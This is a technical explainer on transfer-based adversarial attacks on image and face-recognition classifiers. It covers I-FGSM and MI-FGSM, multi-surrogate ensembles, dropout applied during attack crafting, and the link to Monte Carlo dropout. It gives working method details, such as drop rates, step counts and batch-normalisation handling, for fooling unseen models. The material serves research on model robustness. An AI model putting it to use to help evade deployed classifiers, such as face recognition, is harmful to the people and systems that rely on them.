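# Dropout at inference time in adversarial attacks: random sub-networks, Monte Carlo ensembling and transfer to unseen models

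## What are transferable adversarial examples and dropout?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Much of the research concerns photographs, where a change too faint for most viewers to notice makes a model mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio noted in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

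An adversarial image crafted to fool one model often fools others too. Researchers call this transfer, and it matters because attackers often have no copy of the model they want to fool. They can craft the image on their own model and hope that it transfers. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a neural network. Some researchers now leave it running while they craft the image, because they expect this to make the image transfer more often.

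### The attacker's setting

The limit on the change, $\epsilon$, usually applies separately to each colour value of each pixel. These values run from 0 to 255, and with $\epsilon = 8$ a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Formally, $\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original image, $x^*$ is the adversarial example and the norm is the largest single change. Papers that scale pixels to lie between 0 and 1 write the same limit as 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to 16 or below, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. A larger limit makes an attack easier, so a result at 16 is weak evidence of how the same method would do at 8.

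The attacker computes the change on a surrogate model, whose structure and weights they know, and then tries to fool an unseen model, called the target model, with the finished image. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the internals of the model being attacked, while in a black-box attack they do not. Some black-box attackers send the target many queries and learn from its replies. A transfer attack needs no queries because the attacker finishes the image on the surrogate.

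An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack must produce one wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder. ImageNet, the standard photograph collection in this field, has 1,000 categories, many of them similar, so an untargeted attack may succeed just by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

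The success rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that fool the target or, in a targeted attack, the percentage that it classifies as the attacker's chosen label. Experimenters commonly start from images that every model in the study classifies correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not count as successes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference, gives success rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the surrogate, the target and the dataset.

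### Climbing the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

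Kurakin and colleagues split the move into many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. The field now calls their method the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM:

$$x_0^* = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x J(x_t^*, y) \right) \right\}$$

Here $x_t^*$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, $J$ is the surrogate's loss, $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the image, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component. Clip keeps each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its original value and between 0 and 255. A common setting with $\epsilon = 8$ is ten steps of size 1. For a targeted attack, $y$ is the chosen wrong label and the plus sign before $\alpha$ becomes a minus, so that the steps lower the loss for that label.

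Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running memory of earlier gradients. Their momentum version, MI-FGSM, replaces the current gradient with an accumulated one, $g$, which starts at zero:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y)}{\left\| \nabla_x J(x_t^*, y) \right\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \right\}$$

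Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all steps on one scale, since raw gradients vary considerably in size between steps. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. The method is plain I-FGSM when $\mu = 0$. At $\mu = 1$ it adds up all the scaled gradients so far, and transfer in the experiments peaked at about $\mu = 1$.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

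Running plain I-FGSM for more steps makes the attack stronger against the surrogate but weaker against other models. Dong and colleagues crafted adversarial images on Inception-v3, an image classifier, with $\epsilon = 16$. One FGSM step fooled Inception-v3 72.3% of the time and a related network, Inception-v4, 28.2% of the time. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 100% of the time but Inception-v4 only 22.8% of the time. As they increased the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on unseen models gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

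Newer tests show the same pattern. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, again with $\epsilon = 16$. The table gives their untargeted success rates, in percent, for images crafted on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture.

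| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 |

Researchers describe the result in the I-FGSM row as overfitting, by analogy with a model that has memorised its training data and fails on anything new. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) suggests a geometric explanation. The paper maps the labels that five networks gave across a flat slice through the space of possible images around one photograph. The edges of the correctly labelled region lined up closely across the networks, which helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer at all. However, VGG-16 had a small hole inside that region where its label was wrong, and the other four networks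 had no hole there, so an image in that hole fools only VGG-16.

Dong and colleagues argue that I-FGSM gets trapped in such places because it always takes the locally steepest step. Momentum steadies the direction, and they found that successive changes to the image pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM. One slice through one photograph proves little about image space in general. The decline in transfer with added steps is better evidence, since it shows the surrogate-specific part of the attack growing while the transferable part shrinks.

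Input diversity addresses the same problem by varying the image. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resized and padded the image before about half of the gradient computations, so that the adversarial change had to work on many versions of it. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing can harm transfer when the surrogate is a robust model, one whose training has made it resistant to attack.

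### Attacking several models at once

A more direct remedy is to use more than one surrogate. Liu and colleagues tried this because targeted attacks from a single surrogate almost never transferred. When they crafted a targeted image on one of their five networks, another network gave it the chosen label between 0% and 4% of the time, and allowing larger changes to the image did not help. They reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another, because a weakness they all share is unlikely to be a quirk of any one model.

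They therefore averaged the models' predicted probabilities and attacked the average. For $k$ surrogates, with $p_i(y' \mid x^*)$ the probability that model $i$ gives to the chosen label $y'$, and weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, the attacker looks for the image that minimises

$$-\log \left( \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, p_i(y' \mid x^*) \right)$$

The published objective also penalizes distance from the original image, but this penalty was set to zero in the experiments. With four surrogates and the fifth network held out as the target, the targeted success rate rose to between 11% and 46%.

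The test used only 100 images, and the changes had a root-mean-square size of about 30 on the 0–255 scale, far more than a limit of 8 permits. Untargeted attacks gave a cleaner comparison: images from single surrogates fooled other networks 61% to 95% of the time, while images from four surrogates fooled the held-out network 94% to 100% of the time with smaller changes.

Dong and colleagues found a similar advantage at $\epsilon = 16$ by averaging the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. MI-FGSM on three networks together fooled a held-out Inception-v3 87.9% of the time, against 69.8% for the best of the three alone. They explain this by comparing crafting an adversarial example to training a model. The image corresponds to the weights, the surrogates to the training data, and transfer to generalisation, which is good performance on data outside the training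 set. Adding surrogates is therefore like adding training data.

Attacking several surrogates at once takes a lot of computation. The surrogates need to be accurate and unlike one another, which usually means training each from scratch, and every attack step has to run all of them. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, observe that competition entries generally used no more than ten networks for this reason.

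### Dropout in training

The same difficulty had come up earlier in training. Averaging many separately trained networks reduces overfitting, but training and running them takes more computation than most people have. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) proposed omitting a random half of a network's feature detectors on each training case, and presented this as an efficient form of model averaging. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) described the method in full in *Dropout*.

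For each training case, the procedure draws a mask, a random pattern of zeros and ones with one entry per unit. If $q$ is the drop rate, the probability that a unit is removed, and $h_j$ is the output of unit $j$, then

$$r_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1 - q), \qquad \tilde{h}_j = \frac{r_j \, h_j}{1 - q}$$

The Bernoulli variable $r_j$ is 1 with probability $1 - q$ and 0 otherwise. The next layer receives $\tilde{h}_j$ in place of $h_j$. When $r_j = 0$, dropout removes the unit and all its connections for that training case, and the training gradient flows only through the remaining units.

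Dividing by $1 - q$ makes up for the dropped units. If a unit's output is 3 and the drop rate is 0.5, the next layer receives 0 half the time and 6 the other half, so the average is still 3. Srivastava and colleagues mostly describe an equivalent version that doesn't rescale the outputs during training and shrinks the weights afterwards. They write $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, so their $p$ is $1 - q$ here. They often found it best to drop about 20% of the input units and 50% of the hidden ones.

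Each mask leaves a sub-network of the full network. A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible masks, and training uses only a tiny fraction of them. The sub-networks share one set of weights, so an update to one changes every other sub-network that uses the same connections. Because any unit may be dropped during training, no unit can depend on particular others to correct its errors. Srivastava and colleagues think this is probably the main reason dropout reduces overfitting.

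Users normally switch dropout off after training, so every unit is present and the same image always gives the same output. Because of the rescaling, each unit passes on its average value under random masks, and the full network's prediction approximates an average over all the sub-networks. The two can differ because a deep network is not linear, so feeding it average values does not give the average of its outputs. The approximation worked well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When Srivastava and colleagues averaged the predictions of randomly sampled sub-networks there, a procedure now called Monte Carlo dropout, they needed about 50 sub-networks to match the full network's error rate.

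Dong and colleagues had suggested that other methods for improving generalisation in training might also improve transfer. Li and colleagues took up dropout, applying it to a single trained surrogate while computing the attack. They draw a new mask at each step, so each gradient comes from a different sub-network. If these sub-networks are accurate enough and differ enough from one another, the attacker gets many surrogates by training only one.

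## How does an attack with dropout switched on work, step by step?

In an iterative attack such as I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, dropout changes only the network used to compute the gradient. The surrogate's dropout mask changes from step to step while its weights stay fixed.

### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a drop rate $q$ along with the usual limit, step size and number of steps, and starts from the original image. Each step then goes as follows:

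1. Draw a mask for all the layers with dropout.
2. Run the current image forward through the masked network and compute the loss.
3. Send the gradient back through the same mask, down to the pixels.
4. Update the image to raise the loss and clip it, exactly as in I-FGSM.
5. Discard the mask and draw a new one for the next step.

As a formula, this is I-FGSM with a mask $r_t$ added to the loss:

$$x_{t+1}^* = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x J(x_t^*, y; r_t) \right) \right\}, \qquad r_t \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-q)$$

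In the momentum version, the attacker adds the sub-network's gradient to the running memory $g$, so the direction of each step reflects several sub-networks. The attacker can also add input diversity by transforming the image just before the forward pass.

The backward pass has to use the same mask as the forward pass. A unit that was off did not affect the loss, so its gradient is zero. With a different mask, the gradient would flow through units that were off, and the result would not be the gradient of any network. Standard software reuses the mask automatically.

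The attack must draw a new mask at every step. Li and colleagues tested attacks that used one fixed sub-network for all ten steps. They created the sub-networks with dropout on two surrogates, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, and on four others by randomly rescaling the skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. On all six, the resulting images transferred less often than images from the intact surrogate. A single sub-network is just a slightly damaged copy of the surrogate, and an attack can overfit to it as it can to the intact one.

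Using new masks makes progress on the surrogate uneven, because each step follows the gradient of a different network. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) tracked the distance between two faces that an attack on face recognition models tries to shrink. On the surrogate, this distance fell steadily without dropout or input diversity, while with dropout it fell overall but fluctuated. They also added dropout to an attack that already used momentum and input diversity. The version with dropout did worse at small numbers of steps, but overtook the version without it as they raised the number from 13 towards 1,500.

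### Where the masks go

An attack can reuse the dropout layers the surrogate was trained with, but many image classifiers have none, and others have them only near the output. If the masks sit only near the output, all the sub-networks share the same early layers and differ less from one another. Li and colleagues report that switching on the existing dropout layers did not help transfer in preliminary tests, so they inserted dropout into every block of the network. Zhong and Deng mask the outputs of the convolutional layers. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, mask individual weights instead of units, a variant known as DropConnect.

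An attack that applies dropout throughout the network needs a much lower drop rate than the 50% that is common for hidden units in training. Along a path back through 20 masked layers, with one unit in each, the gradient gets through only if all 20 units survive. The chance of that is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, at a drop rate of 0.5, and $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, at a drop rate of 0.01. The same calculation applies to each of the vast number of such paths in a network.

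Li and colleagues set the dropout rate separately for each network, at the point where accuracy had dropped by about 10%, which was 0.006 for Inception-v3 and 0.012 for Inception-v4. Zhong and Deng used rates from 0.025 to 0.1, and Su and colleagues from 0.01 to 0.05. Zhong and Deng found that attack success first rose and then fell as they increased the rate. According to them, the sub-networks are nearly identical at very low rates, while at high rates they can no longer recognise faces and their gradients become meaningless.

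### Whether to rescale

An attacker can keep or skip the division by $1-q$ that dropout uses in training. The dropout layer in the PyTorch library applies it automatically in training mode and leaves its input unchanged in test mode. Li and colleagues also apply the division, while the published formulas of Zhong and Deng and of Su and colleagues only multiply by the mask.

At a drop rate of 0.006 the choice hardly matters. At 0.05 it might, because the shortfall compounds. In a simple chain of 20 layers, each passing on 5% less than usual, the last layer would receive about 36% of its usual input. The sign step would cancel a uniform shrinking of the gradient, but in a real network weaker inputs also change which units are active, so the gradient's direction can change too.

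The notation for these attacks can mislead anyone reimplementing them. Taken literally, Zhong and Deng's formula sets a mask entry to 1 with probability $p_d$, which would keep only a tenth of the units at $p_d = 0.1$. But they call $p_d$ the drop rate and note that the method reduces to the attack without dropout at $p_d = 0$, so the probability of keeping a unit must be $1 - p_d$.

### Why batch normalisation stays in test mode

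Most modern image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each unit's output and divide by a standard deviation. In training mode, these layers compute both values from the current batch of images. They also keep running estimates of both, which they use instead in test mode, according to PyTorch's documentation.

Software usually switches the whole network between training and test mode at once, so an attacker who turns dropout on by putting the surrogate into training mode also changes how batch normalisation behaves. The gradient for one image then depends on which other images are in the batch. *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023) describes *Monte Carlo batch normalisation*, which uses this effect deliberately as a source of randomness. In a dropout attack, the same effect would add a second kind of randomness,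 and an experimenter could not tell which of the two had helped.

The running estimates would also shift with every forward pass, so the surrogate would change during the attack. Adversarial images make this worse because their statistics differ from those of clean images, as *DisCoPatch* (2025) notes. Common attacks such as FGSM and I-FGSM avoid these problems by computing their gradients in test mode, according to *Efficient ConvBN Blocks for Transfer Learning and Beyond* (2023). A dropout attack can avoid them by putting the whole surrogate into test mode and then switching only the dropout back on.

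Test mode has a cost of its own. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, point out that rescaling preserves a unit's mean but not its variance. If a unit's output has mean $c$ and variance $v$ across images, then after dropout with rescaling the variance is

$$\frac{c^2 + v}{1 - q} - c^2$$

With $c = v = 1$ and a drop rate of 0.5, the variance rises from 1 to 3. If the attacked surrogate was trained without dropout, its stored variance is still 1, which is too small. Li, Chen and colleagues studied the opposite case, where networks are trained with dropout and tested without it, so the stored variance is too large. They found that such errors can grow from layer to layer. At a drop rate of 0.01 the variance is only 1.02, which is another reason to keep the rate low.

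### Testing the finished image

The experimenter uses masks only while crafting the image, then tests the finished image on the target with every unit present, as the target's owner would run it. Masking the target would also inflate the success rate. The sub-networks that Li and colleagues used were noticeably less accurate than the full networks, so a masked target would misclassify some images without any attack. Selecting images that the full target classifies correctly would not remove those errors. The success rate would also vary with the masks drawn for the test.

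### One sub-network per step or many

The procedure above attacks one sub-network per step, which Li and colleagues call a longitudinal ensemble. The alternative is a standard ensemble, which runs $N$ sub-networks at every step and combines them before moving the image. In terms of gradients, the two updates are:

$$\text{longitudinal: } \; \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x J(x_t^*, y; r_t) \right) \qquad \text{standard: } \; \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t^*, y; r^{(i)}) \right)$$

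Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. The table counts the passes for ten steps.

| Attack | Networks per step | Different networks in all | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Longitudinal ensemble | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard ensemble, same ten masks throughout | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard ensemble, ten new masks per step | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

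Drawing a mask takes almost no computation, so the longitudinal ensemble needs about as much computation as an attack without dropout. The standard ensemble needs ten times as much for the same ten sub-networks. A graphics processor can run the ten sub-networks of one step in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

On the two surrogates where Li and colleagues used dropout, the extra passes helped little by themselves. Switching from the longitudinal ensemble to a standard ensemble of ten fixed sub-networks changed the average success rate on other models by between −0.7 and +3.2 percentage points. Replacing the fixed masks with new ones at each step helped much more, without extra computation. For I-FGSM on Inception-v3, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 12.3%. The total number of different sub-networks therefore seems to matter more than the number averaged at each step.

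Later attacks often use a number in between. Su and colleagues average five masked gradients per step in their main tests and run up to 1,000 steps, so each image takes up to 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes. In a targeted attack from ResNet-50, going from 300 steps with one gradient each to 500 steps with five raised the average success rate by 15.9 percentage points but required about eight times as many passes. Other attacks also improved with more computation, but by a smaller amount.

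*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) shows why it helps to average at least a few draws per step. Its attack alters training images instead of test images, but it uses dropout in a similar way. With one draw per step, the random masks made the loss vary so much that the optimisation had trouble converging. Averaging three draws steadied it and gave an 8.5% higher success rate.

### A two-pixel example

The standard ensemble averages the gradients and then takes the sign, while the longitudinal ensemble takes the sign of each gradient and adds up the steps. The two orders can produce different perturbations.

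Suppose the surrogate is linear and has three features, A, B and C. They contribute +3, −1 and −1 to the gradient on pixel 1, and +1, +1 and +1 to the gradient on pixel 2. Without dropout, the gradients are $3 - 1 - 1 = +1$ and $1 + 1 + 1 = +3$. Both signs are +1, so I-FGSM moves both pixels up by the same amount.

With a drop rate of 0.5, each of the eight possible masks is equally likely:

| Features kept | Gradient on pixel 1 | Sign | Gradient on pixel 2 | Sign |
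|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | +3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| A, B | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| A, C | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B, C | −2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| A, B, C | +1 | +1 | +3 | +1 |

Pixel 1 has four positive signs and three negative ones, so its average sign is $(4 - 3)/8 = +0.125$. Pixel 2 has seven positive signs and no negative ones, so its average is $7/8 = +0.875$. Rescaling would double every gradient in the table without changing any signs.

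After eight steps of size 1, the plain attack has raised both pixels by 8. On average, the dropout attack has raised pixel 1 by 1 and pixel 2 by 7, so most of its change is now in pixel 2, on which all the features agree.

Whether dropout helps depends on the target. Suppose the target is also linear but lacks feature A, so its gradients are −2 on pixel 1 and +2 on pixel 2. The plain attack changes its loss by $8 \times (-2) + 8 \times 2 = 0$, while the dropout attack raises it by $1 \times (-2) + 7 \times 2 = 12$ on average. If the target lacks B or C instead, its gradient is +2 on both pixels, and the plain attack raises the loss by 32, compared with an average of 16 for the dropout attack. The plain attack is also stronger on the surrogate itself, where it raises the loss by 32, compared with 22. In this example, dropout weakens the attack on models that share feature A but gives it some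 effect on a model that doesn't.

The shift is much smaller at the drop rates attackers use. At a rate of 0.05, the average signs are about 0.90 and 1.00. But a real gradient passes through many masked layers, and each adds randomness.

Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, worked out the general rule for training, where the noise comes from random batches of data instead of masks. If a noisy gradient has the correct sign with probability $\rho$, its average sign has size $2\rho - 1$. For normally distributed noise, this depends only on how large the average gradient $m$ is compared with its standard deviation $s$:

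$$2\rho - 1 = \mathrm{erf}\left( \frac{|m|}{\sqrt{2}\, s} \right)$$

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. In the example with rescaling, pixel 1 has $m = 1$ and $s = \sqrt{9 + 1 + 1} \approx 3.3$, while pixel 2 has $m = 3$ and $s = \sqrt{1 + 1 + 1} \approx 1.7$. The formula gives 0.24 and 0.92, which only roughly match 0.125 and 0.875 because three features are too few for the noise to be close to normal. The pattern is still the same. When large contributions cancel out, $s$ is large compared with $m$ and the average sign is closer to 0.

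In this linear model, dropout with rescaling does not change the average gradient. The pixel 1 column of the table adds up to 4, so its average over the eight masks is 0.5, which rescaling doubles to +1. The pixel 2 column adds up to 12, so its average is 1.5, which rescaling doubles to +3. These are the gradients without dropout, so a standard ensemble over all eight masks would take the same steps as the plain attack. Dropout's whole effect here comes from taking the sign before averaging. Momentum should weaken that effect, since MI-FGSM adds up gradients from several steps before it takes the sign.

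Real networks are not linear, so masks can change the average gradient too. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If such a unit receives +2 from one feature and −3 from another, its total is −1, so it is off and no gradient passes through it. A mask that removes the second feature turns the unit on and lets the gradient through. The average over masks then includes a gradient that is absent from the full network. On both surrogates where Li and colleagues used dropout, an attack on a standard ensemble of ten sub-networks transferred better than the plain attack. Non-linearity is a likely reason, though ten masks are too few to average out all the noise.

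## Is this the same thing as Monte Carlo dropout?

Monte Carlo dropout and the dropout attack are only partly the same. Both run a trained network repeatedly under random masks and use the results to estimate an average. But Monte Carlo dropout averages predictions for one fixed image, while the attack follows the gradient of a loss as the image changes. Monte Carlo dropout also has a well-known but disputed Bayesian interpretation, and most dropout attacks don't meet the conditions for it.

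### Averaging predictions over masks

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave Monte Carlo dropout its name and its best-known justification. The user leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network $T$ times with a new mask each time, and averages the outputs. For a classifier, the averaged probability of label $y$ is

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} p(y \mid x; r^{(i)})$$

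where $p(y \mid x; r)$ is the probability that the sub-network with mask $r$ gives to $y$. The spread of the $T$ outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty. In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for a prediction far beyond the data. With dropout off, the network gave an implausible value and no sign of doubt. With Monte Carlo dropout the value was still implausible, but the sub-networks disagreed widely about it.

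Srivastava and colleagues had already averaged sub-networks in this way. The new part was the argument that the average approximates a Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian doesn't settle on one set of weights. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and update it on the training data $D$ to get a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. The prediction is then an average over all possible weights $w$:

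$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w) \, p(w \mid D) \, dw$$

This integral is intractable for a neural network. Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a distribution that is easy to sample. They draw from it by taking one trained set of weights and randomly zeroing those attached to dropped units. Each mask is a random draw of weights, and averaging over $T$ masks gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the integral.

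Gal and Ghahramani argue that this distribution resembles the posterior because of how the network was trained. To fit an approximate distribution to a posterior, statisticians often minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In their derivation, this amounts to minimising the training loss averaged over masks, plus a penalty on large weights. Ordinary dropout training with such a penalty already does this, using one random mask per training example. They conclude that this training approximates a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution on functions.

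The argument therefore holds only if the network was trained with dropout before every weight layer and with the penalty on large weights. The test masks must also cover the same layers at the same drop rates, because training fitted the weights to that distribution of masks.

Two recent astronomy papers follow this procedure. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) samples its test masks at the drop rate used in training. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) adds dropout layers to an existing design and trains the network with them before sampling masks. The network's accuracy was clearly highest at drop rates between 8% and 18%.

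### The attack as an expected loss

A dropout attack can be written as an attempt to maximise the surrogate's expected loss over masks:

$$\max_{\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} F(x^*), \qquad F(x^*) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[ J(x^*, y; r) \right] = \sum_r P(r) \, J(x^*, y; r)$$

Here $P(r)$ is the probability of drawing mask $r$. The sum has a term for every possible mask, which is far too many to compute. But the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

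$$\nabla_x F(x^*) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[ \nabla_x J(x^*, y; r) \right]$$

The gradient under one random mask is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $F$. Any single estimate may be far off, but the errors average to zero over all masks. Averaging the gradients from $N$ independent masks keeps the estimate unbiased and divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$, so four masks halve it.

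Dropout training uses the same one-sample estimate, with the roles of image and weights exchanged.

The same formula covers other random surrogates. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses it for surrogates whose weights are sampled from a normal distribution around the trained weights instead of with dropout masks. Evaluators can also use the estimator on a target that randomises its own predictions, by averaging gradients over the target's random draws. The randomness is then part of the model under test, whereas a dropout attacker adds it to the surrogate.

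### Sampling at a moving image

Monte Carlo dropout applies all $T$ masks to the same input, so all its samples estimate the same quantity. A longitudinal ensemble updates the image after every mask, so the first gradient estimates $\nabla_x F$ at the original image, the second estimates it one step away, and so on. Adding ten of these gradients therefore does not give a ten-sample estimate of the gradient at any single image.

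The samples also affect one another, because each mask changes the image at which the attack computes the next gradient. Each new mask is still drawn independently, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the average gradient over masks at the current image. Stochastic gradient descent works under the same conditions, since the weights change after every random batch of data.

If the steps are small, $\nabla_x F$ changes little between them, and successive samples estimate nearly the same gradient. But attacks often use large steps. With ten steps of size 1 and a limit of 8, a pixel value can reach the edge of the permitted range in eight steps, and the loss can change greatly on the way.

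### Momentum and the sign step

Plain I-FGSM turns each gradient into a step immediately, so any averaging happens only as the steps add up in the image. MI-FGSM averages gradients in its momentum term, but at $\mu = 1$ nine of the ten gradients behind the tenth step come from earlier versions of the image. The first step still depends on a single dropout mask.

MI-FGSM also divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it, so sub-networks with large gradients lose their extra influence on the average. Suppose an image has two pixels and two masks are equally likely. One mask gives the gradient $(9, 1)$ and the other gives $(-4, 0)$. Their average is $(2.5, 0.5)$, so raising pixel 1 raises the expected loss. After the division, the gradients become $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, which add up to $(-0.1, 0.1)$, so MI-FGSM lowers pixel 1. The effect should be weaker at the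 low drop rates that attackers use, where the sub-networks' gradients are probably closer in size.

The sign step causes a similar bias even without momentum. The two-pixel example in the previous section showed it shrinking some changes, and it can also reverse them. Suppose the gradient on one pixel value is −1 under nine-tenths of the masks and +19 under the rest. The average gradient is $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 19 = +1$, so the attacker should raise the pixel value to increase the expected loss. With one mask per step, the attack lowers it nine times out of ten. Averaging several masks before taking the sign reduces the problem:

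| Masks averaged per step | Chance that the pixel value goes up | Average sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.80 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.46 |
| 10 | 65% | +0.30 |

So the gradient estimate is unbiased, but the update made from it is biased. It is less clear whether this harms the attack, because the expected loss on the surrogate is only a proxy for the loss on the target. With one mask per step, taking the sign gives every sub-network equal weight, however large its gradient. Letting the more common gradients outweigh the rare +19 may help transfer if the +19 comes from a quirk of a few sub-networks, but it wastes the step if the +19 reflects a weakness that the target shares.

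### The average loss and the loss of the average

Monte Carlo dropout averages probabilities, and the attack averages losses. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and the order of the logarithm and the average matters. If two sub-networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then

$$\frac{-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1}{2} \approx 1.204, \qquad -\ln\left( \frac{0.9 + 0.1}{2} \right) \approx 0.693$$

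The average loss is never below the loss of the averaged prediction, and the two are equal only if every sub-network gives the same probability. An attacker who maximises one may choose a different image from an attacker who maximises the other. Suppose that one possible change to the image would affect only the sub-network that is already fooled, while another would affect only the one that still answers correctly:

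| True-class probabilities | Average loss | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (before) | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 2.355 | 0.787 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 1.407 | 1.050 |

The average loss favours the first change, even though the sub-network it affects was already wrong. The loss of the average favours the second. The gradients show why. Averaging the losses gives each sub-network's loss gradient the same weight. Taking the loss of the average instead weights each one by its true-class probability:

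$$\nabla_x \left[ -\ln \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \right] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j} \, \nabla_x \left( -\ln p_i \right)$$

In the example, the sub-network that the attack has not yet fooled gets a weight of 0.9, and the other gets 0.1.

In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, and the probabilities are those of that label. The weighting then favours sub-networks that already give the label a higher probability, so the loss of the averaged prediction can become small while some sub-networks still give the label little probability. The average of the sub-networks' losses stays high if even a few give it almost none. Liu and colleagues used the loss of the averaged prediction for their targeted attacks on several surrogates, while an attack that averages gradients over masks uses the average of the losses.

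Li, Guo and colleagues use both forms. They start with the goal of minimising the true class's average probability over sampled surrogates, which is the same as maximising the loss of the average prediction. In practice, they maximise the average of the samples' losses instead.

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, connect the two in a family of training objectives. For $K$ masks with losses $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_K$, and leaving out a constant and the penalty on the weights, the loss for one example is

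$$L_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\alpha \ell_k} \right)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the average loss, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the loss of the average prediction. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.916, which is between the other two values.

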